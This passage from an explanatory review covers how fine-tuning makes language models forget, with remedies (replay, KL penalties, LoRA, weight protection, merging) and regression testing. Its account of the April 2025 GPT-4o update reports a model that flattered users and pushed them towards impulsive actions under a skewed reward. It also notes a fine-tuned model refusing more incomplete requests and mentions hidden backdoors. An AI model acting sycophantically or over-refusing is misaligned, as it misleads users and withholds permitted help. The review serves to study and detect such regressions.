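| The same at a lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| With a divergence penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| On the model's own rephrasings | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

Rephrasing each training passage in the model's own words did not protect the model's ability to follow instructions. This is probably because rephrasing made the style familiar but left facts that contradicted what the model had learned, so training still had to raise the probability of statements the model considered unlikely.

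DiSC, the researchers' own method, uses two copies of the model. A frozen teacher receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next sentence. The student receives only that next sentence and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so it has to absorb information from the beginning of the passage. Because the teacher is the same model with extra information, its probabilities are a target closer to the model's existing behaviour than the raw text would be. Each batch requires an additional pass through the teacher.

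*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* describes a related method for teaching skills that Shenfeld and colleagues published in 2026. A teacher model is given a worked demonstration and supervises the student model's own answers, so the method needs no reward.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested whether divergence on the training text predicted forgetting in two of their models. For instruction following and mathematics, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, with no consistent sign. Each correlation used only six runs, so even the largest would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The test doesn't confirm that divergence predicts forgetting when models learn new facts, but it is too small to rule this out.

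Skills that had improved more after pretraining tended to decline more during ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation between improvement and decline was 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Fine-tuning thus tended to move the models back towards their pretrained behaviour.

### Replaying old text

Replay measures changes on old material directly. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

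L = L_new + λ · L_replay

The constant λ sets how strongly training protects old behaviour. L_replay can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text, or KL(old‖new) on that text, which compares the updated model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy from before the update.

Developers often no longer have the old text, but a language model can generate a substitute. Pretraining teaches it to imitate the distribution of its training data, so text sampled from it resembles that data. On such samples, the two versions of L_replay are closely related:

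KL(old‖new) = average of [log P_old(text) − log P_new(text)]

The average is over text written by the old model. The first term doesn't depend on the new parameters, so lowering the next-token loss on this text also lowers the divergence.

The divergence gives a less noisy signal than the next-token loss. Suppose the old and updated models both assign probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible next tokens. The gradient of the divergence is zero because the models agree. The next-token loss treats the sampled token as the only correct one, so it pushes the first token's logit up by 0.4 in 60% of cases and down by 0.6 in the other 40%. These changes cancel only on average.

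Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The divergence penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or generated by the model. Next-token replay led to only slightly more forgetting. Keeping forgetting this low requires spare capacity, which some of their smaller models lacked.

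They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, using about 200,000 examples. The model's original training data is not public, but when given only the marker that opens a text, the model generated samples that resembled pretraining data, including a scientific title, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. Using these samples with the divergence penalty almost completely prevented forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

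Replaying text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, worked just as well with the divergence penalty, but with the ordinary next-token loss it made forgetting worse than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss made the model learn another new dataset, while the divergence penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. The choice of loss therefore matters when a developer replaces lost data with similar text.

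Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, report that very little replay can help. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on medical exam questions and measured forgetting across 57 subjects:

| Replay | Forgetting | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 78.0% |
| 100 real examples | 0.142 | 77.5% |
| 100 examples generated by the model | 0.070 | 78.5% |

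The evidence that generated examples work better than real ones is weaker than the evidence that replay helps. Marek and colleagues found no advantage for generated examples with the divergence penalty, and Narula and colleagues list several validation checks as future work.

Replay takes extra computation. In most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues processed one batch of old text for each batch of new text, which doubles the computation per step. The divergence penalty also requires the frozen model's predictions, which brings the total to about 2.3 times that of training on new text alone, using the usual estimate that computing gradients takes twice as much work as computing outputs. Generating the samples adds further computation. Smaller shares of old text require less, and as little as 1% helped considerably in Bethune and colleagues' experiments.

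Replay also preserved accuracy on earlier tasks less well than reinforcement learning in one direct comparison. Lai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 4.4 points with supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 points when they added 25% replay, and 0.4 points with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They replayed stored examples and did not test a divergence penalty on generated text.

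### Slow training and fast training

Lowering the learning rate requires no old data or second model, but it makes training slower. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on Spanish, lower learning rates led to less forgetting of English. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

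Replay, which mixes old and new text in the same batch, let the models train at a high learning rate and reach the Spanish target much sooner without forgetting much English. It adds work to each step, but can shorten the whole run by reducing the number of steps.

Developers usually lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of pretraining, and a model trained further at that rate learns little from new text. For continued pretraining, they therefore raise the rate again, which is called re-warming, but this disrupts what the model has already learned.

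In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate again, then lowered it during the update, and mixed old data in with the new. For a model with 405 million parameters, this matched the average results of retraining from scratch on all the data, whether the new text was English or German. It also worked for a model with 10 billion parameters when the new text was English. The developer has to keep some of the old data but uses much less compute than retraining on all of it would take.

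### Does LoRA forget less?

Researchers disagree about how well LoRA preserves old behaviour, and much of the disagreement comes from the learning rate. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the score for old abilities was 0.617 with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. Much of the mathematical text was ordinary English, which may explain why neither method caused much forgetting.

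LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but not only because it learns less. In experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues, LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well. The exceptions came at high learning rates.

Marek and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. When they fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter model on mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, so learning less does not guarantee forgetting less. The result is weaker evidence about how well LoRA can perform, because they used the same low learning rate for every method and LoRA often needs a higher one.

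*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the results. It reproduced the 2024 finding when it used only the learning rate that was best for learning. But full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. When the experiments covered a range of rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. The published trade-off curves are for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained with the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) in pretraining and fine-tuning.

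The figures from Padmanabhan and colleagues fit this explanation in a larger and newer model. LoRA caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning all the weights at a lower learning rate did slightly better than LoRA on every measure in their table. The comparison somewhat favours full fine-tuning, because they chose its lower rate to preserve old abilities and ran LoRA at only one rate. LoRA's protection also varied with the data. When the same model was trained on biomedical documents, LoRA reduced instruction following about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

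LoRA needs less memory for training, and a developer can easily undo it. But these results give little reason to expect it to preserve old behaviour better than well-tuned full fine-tuning.

### Protecting important weights

An older approach limits changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

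L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ F_k · (θ_k − θ_k,old)²

F_k estimates how sensitive the old answers are to parameter k. If one parameter has a sensitivity of 100 and another a sensitivity of 1, moving the first adds a hundred times as much to the sum as moving the second by the same distance. For small changes, half the sum approximates KL(old‖new) on old prompts, if one ignores interactions between parameters. The method is meant to keep old answers the same by penalising changes to the weights.

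To estimate F, the developer must compute gradients in another pass through old data, then store F and the old value for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 16 billion extra numbers. The approximation may also be inaccurate after a large update. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, a sensitivity-weighted measure of change predicted forgetting much less well than the divergence itself did.

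Luo and colleagues developed a version that uses fewer resources, called Continual Policy Optimization (CPO). After each task, it marks the parameters that changed most and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. In the five-task experiment described above, CPO's average accuracy was 69.7% just after learning each task and 67.3% after all five, compared with 70.1% and 55.9% for GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters barely helped, so the benefit depended on which parameters were protected.

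CPO needs no old data and no separate estimate of F, but it must keep the previous weights and a record of which ones to protect. The model trained with CPO averaged 64.3 on the 11 other benchmarks, up from the original model's 59.5, but its score on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2 to 49.4. CPO starts protecting parameters only after the first task, so it does not directly protect what the model learned before then.

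### Keeping updates outside the weights

Another option is to apply an update only when a question needs it. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, developed such a method, called ReGrad. It divides documents into passages of up to 200 tokens and calculates, for each passage, the gradient that would train a set of LoRA matrices on it. It stores these gradients instead of applying them. When a user asks a question, a search system finds the most relevant passages, and the model takes one temporary step:

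θ_question = θ − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

Here θ is the LoRA parameters, g₁ to g_K are the stored gradients of the K retrieved passages, and α sets the step sizes. After answering, the model returns to θ, so updates from new documents never accumulate in the weights, and a developer can delete a fact by deleting its gradient.

An ordinary gradient mainly helps a model reproduce a passage word for word. Su and colleagues therefore first train θ and α so that one step on a passage improves answers to questions about it. The changes from this training stay in place for every question, so ReGrad prevents repeated drift but does not leave the original model completely unchanged.

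ReGrad, which retrieves parameter changes, scored 59.2 on average across nine tests in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary continued training on the documents scored 29.6, and placing the retrieved passages in the prompt scored about 42. Much of ReGrad's lead probably comes from practice in answering questions, since a fine-tuned model that received no documents scored 51.4. A fine-tuned version of an earlier method that also retrieves parameter changes scored 57.5, slightly less than ReGrad.

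The stored gradients can take up far more space than the documents. For one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix with LoRA at rank 16, each gradient has about 131,000 numbers, or 262 kilobytes at two bytes each, while a 200-token passage takes up about one kilobyte as text. A million passages would need 262 gigabytes for that matrix alone. The model would also have to change its weights for every question. ReGrad also depends on the search system finding the right passage, because a stored gradient has no effect on the answer unless it is retrieved.

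## How much do the updates made in practice change existing behaviour?

Researchers who study forgetting often choose data that will cause it, such as Korean text for a model trained mainly on English. Developers try to avoid forgetting, and they can discard a bad update before release. Released models may therefore have lost less than laboratory experiments suggest. Harmon and colleagues tested this on about 30 pairs of public models, each pair showing one model before and after a stage of training. They used 12 public benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subjects, and later added six sets of mathematics problems with written answers.

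### What released models lost and gained

The table gives the range across models at each stage, as a share of all questions and corrected for guessing:

| Training stage | Pairs | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
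| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same with much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Forgetting was below 10% in 22 of these 31 pairs, between 10% and 20% in seven, and above 20% in two. Those two were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (21.4%) and OpenMath2 (28.8%). The Qwen model often did not follow the required answer format and sometimes produced random text in several languages, so part of its measured forgetting comes from unusable answers. Harmon and colleagues list OpenMath2 among the models trained from an instruction-tuned model, but its starting scores are those of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it seems to belong in the table's row for base models.

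When Meta turned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model, the share of questions it answered correctly rose only from 54.5% to 55.1%, but this average hides most of the changes. The model stopped answering 10.8% of the questions correctly and started answering another 11.4% correctly.

The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. After instruction tuning, most models correctly answered another 14% to 22% of the questions on mathematics benchmarks, and reasoning training of base models added about 50% on problems with written answers. Some of the gain comes from prompting, because the base models saw a few worked examples and answered the MMLU questions without writing out any reasoning, whereas the trained models reasoned step by step. Harmon and colleagues accept that much of the gain reflects better access to knowledge already in the model. The comparison is cleaner when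 both models in a pair are instruction-tuned. In one such pair, training on the small dataset behind s1.1 raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on written mathematics by 32.2 percentage points, but backward transfer over all subjects was only 6.2%.

The losses were largest in the categories called culture and knowledge. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost the answers to 25.3% of the culture questions, and Qwen2.5-14B lost the answers to 23.4% of the knowledge questions. The tests cover less than these category names suggest. The culture category has only two tasks, recommending films and judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. The knowledge category includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The results show that these models lost some answers they used to give, but are weak evidence that instruction tuning erases cultural knowledge in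 general.

The distance between the old and new weights did not predict how much a model forgot. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's weights moved more than a hundred times as far as s1.1's, but it forgot 7.6%, compared with 7.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. OpenThinker's weights moved less than a tenth as far as OpenThinker3's, but it forgot more, 12.6% compared with 8.4%. The total change in the weights was also a poor predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

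### Why supervised and reinforcement training look alike

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between models trained with supervised fine-tuning and models trained with reinforcement learning. The controlled comparisons described earlier, however, mostly found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

One pair of released models allows a nearly fair comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation, because both started from Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on answers written by a larger reasoning model. QwQ forgot 5.4% and gained 10.3%; the distilled model forgot 6.0% and gained 10.0%. So the two methods can produce nearly the same result, at least with good data and a large model.

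The other models differ not only in type of training but also in starting model, subject and amount of data, and some went through both types of training. The paper is inconsistent about OpenThinker3, which it describes as a product of supervised fine-tuning in its main text and of reinforcement learning in an appendix. The models also learned different amounts. Intellect-2, trained with reinforcement learning, forgot only 1.3%, but it gained only 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed it. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing runs with equal scores on the new task.

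Changing the prompt between base and trained models adds apparent losses to both groups, which makes a real difference between them harder to see. Developers also choose which version to release. If they adjust the learning rate and the data until the model keeps its old abilities, a method that needs more adjustment will look as safe as one that needs little. The survey therefore shows that the type of training is a poor guide to how much a released model has forgotten, but not that changing only the type would have no effect.

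Harmon and colleagues think the choice of data matters more. Models trained on code or mathematics alone tended to forget more than models trained on a mixture, as one would expect if the mixture works as partial replay. But their groups are no better controlled here, and a more careful test gave less encouraging results.

### Behaviour that knowledge tests miss

That test comes from Thede and colleagues, some of whom work at the information company Thomson Reuters. Their legal and medical training imitates how an organisation would adapt a finished chat model to its own field. Their suite, CapTrack, draws about 19,300 items from 28 benchmarks and sorts them into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They tested each model three times. Changes are relative to the model's starting score, so a fall from 50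 to 45 is a change of −10%. They call a fall of 5% to 10% moderate, 10% to 20% major and anything larger catastrophic. Language models grade 14 of the 52 measures. When the researchers compared ten such graders, the relative changes typically varied by only about one percentage point.

After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, the average changes by model family included:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
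|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Coverage of relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Gemma also became far more likely to refuse requests that lacked a detail, and its compliance fell by 54.9%. Llama models' performance in languages other than English fell by up to 29.4%, and Qwen models were also vulnerable. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but lost 16.4% on the multilingual measure, a drop that a developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed.

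Not all of these changes are damage. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers without bullet points, and a model that imitates concise examples is doing what it was trained to do. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some drift depends on the application, but still label a large enough fall in length catastrophic. The fall in coverage is more worrying, because the shorter answers also left out relevant points.

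Preference training with DPO caused much less drift. In a comparison with the same amount of data, mix of subjects and training settings, the average change was −2.71% with DPO and −12.66% with supervised fine-tuning. The DPO loss suggests why. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it is

L = −log σ(β·m), where m = log[P(y⁺)/P_old(y⁺)] − log[P(y⁻)/P_old(y⁻)]

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), P_old comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β·m). At the start, m is 0 and this factor is 0.5. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.007 when m reaches 50, so training nearly stops once the model separates the two answers well enough. Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the written answer until it is close to 1.

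But the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so both can become less likely, as happened in the squeezing-effect experiments. Methods trained with the same settings may also learn different amounts. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods at equal new-task scores, SimPO, another preference method, forgot roughly as much as supervised fine-tuning. SimPO has no frozen copy in its loss, which may explain part of the difference.

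DPO also reversed some of the earlier drift when Thede and colleagues applied it after supervised fine-tuning. In the Llama models, coverage was 14.1% below its original level after supervised fine-tuning and 4.8% above it after DPO. Instruction following went from 13.5% below its original level to 1.7% below. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses a behaviour without erasing it, but the DPO stage used 126,000 preference pairs and may have retaught some of the behaviour.

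To test whether the specialised subject caused the losses, the researchers replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of general training data from Tulu 3, a public collection. This reduced some losses and increased others, which shows that broad data alone does not preserve a chat model's behaviour. Adding variety to a narrow dataset may still help; this test cannot rule that out, because the legal mixture was already half general data.

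### Averaging the old and new weights

Suppose a developer finds unwanted changes after training has finished. A cheap remedy is to average the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

Averaging the two models' parameters requires no data or further training, but it can fail badly when the models are far apart. For example, a network might output the product of two parameters, a · b. If the old model has a = 1 and b = 4, and the new one has a = 4 and b = 1, both output 4. Averaging their parameters gives a = b = 2.5 and an output of 6.25. If the new model had moved only to a = 1.25 and b = 3.2, it would still output 4, and the averaged model would output 4.05.

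Harmon and colleagues saw the same pattern. Averaging helped OpenThinker slightly, and its weights had moved little. OpenThinker3's weights had moved more than ten times as far, and after averaging it often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer. Averaging Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model preserved neither the base model's broad knowledge nor Qwen2.5-Coder's specialised skill.

Thede and colleagues used a more elaborate method to merge the original and trained versions of medium-sized models. Giving the trained version more weight improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Changing the rank of a LoRA update had a similar effect. Developers can use either method to choose a balance between legal performance and forgetting, but neither eliminated the trade-off.

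### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

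The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted to make the model more intuitive and helpful. The company usually made such updates by supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April version added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving user memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

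An invented example shows how a modest change in the rewards can reverse a model's habits. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.6 + 0.1w  flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

The candid answer earns the higher reward as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery in every conversation where users' ratings favour it. Keeping the new model close to the old one offers limited protection here, because the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour.

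Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release evaluations. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem, because a measure of immediate approval will tend to favour a sycophantic model.

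OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. It then restored the earlier version of the model. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change its training methods and give users more opportunities for feedback. In its second account, it added that personality or reliability problems could now block a launch despite good numerical results, that some users could volunteer to test models early, and that hands-on testing would count for more.

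The two accounts are unusually detailed, but both come from OpenAI, the developer. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new reward signal contributed compared with the other changes.

### How a regression test works

A regression test checks whether a new version of a system still does what the old one did. With ordinary software, the same input usually gives the same output, so any difference needs an explanation. A language model samples its answers, so two runs of the same version can give different answers. The tester needs a fixed set of items, identical prompts and sampling settings, and a measurement of how often the old version's answers differ between runs.

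Repeated sampling makes the changes easier to see. Suppose an update lowers the chance of a correct answer to one question from 90% to 60%. A tester who runs each version once will see a change from right to wrong 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), but would see one 9% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 20 runs of each, the old version gives about 18 correct answers and the new one about 12, a difference that is much harder to mistake for noise.

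The tester then counts changes in both directions. Imagine 1,000 questions on which 60 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of roughly

√(60 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.01, or 1 point

If 20 answers had changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, accuracy would also have fallen by 2 points, but the standard error would have been only 0.45 points, making this much stronger evidence of a real decline. If the two versions had answered different sets of 1,000 questions, with accuracy near 80%, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, and a 2-point fall could easily have been due to chance.

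A test also has to cover subjects and habits that the update was not meant to change, as CapTrack does with multilingual and incomplete requests. To check for sycophancy, a tester can ask a question neutrally and then ask it again after stating a wrong opinion. If the old version adopts the wrong opinion 8% of the time and the new one 20%, the update has changed the model's behaviour, even if its answers to the neutral questions are as good as before. Some prompts should resemble the new training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when a question's format resembled that of the fine-tuning examples.

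Testing many subjects produces false alarms. If a tester checks 100 subjects and flags each change that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, the tester will flag about five subjects even when nothing has changed. Retesting the flagged subjects with new questions separates most of the false alarms from the real declines. New questions also help because a fixed test can leak into the training data and make a later version look better than it is.

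Rare behaviour is still hard to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers to the right kind of prompt. Even a much larger test would miss a backdoor that needs an unknown trigger.

### What outsiders cannot see

Harmon and colleagues could compare models because the models' developers had published the weights from before and after training. With a closed model, an outsider usually cannot measure the distance between the weights, freeze part of the network or retrain it to see whether a lost ability returns. If the service does not provide token probabilities, the outsider also cannot calculate the loss on old text or the KL divergence.

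Outsiders can still send the same questions to a closed model at different times, but they must have saved the old answers, because the developer may withdraw the earlier version. The product's name doesn't reliably identify the version they are testing. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, for example, had received five major updates by May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*). Answers may also change because of a new system prompt, a search tool or a filter, without any further training.

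The failed updates that developers never release are the hardest to study. If a company trains ten versions and publishes only the one that kept most of its old abilities, outsiders see little forgetting and learn nothing about the other nine. This applies to both open and closed models. The low to moderate forgetting seen in public models therefore comes from updates that passed their developers' checks, and forgetting may be greater in training runs generally.
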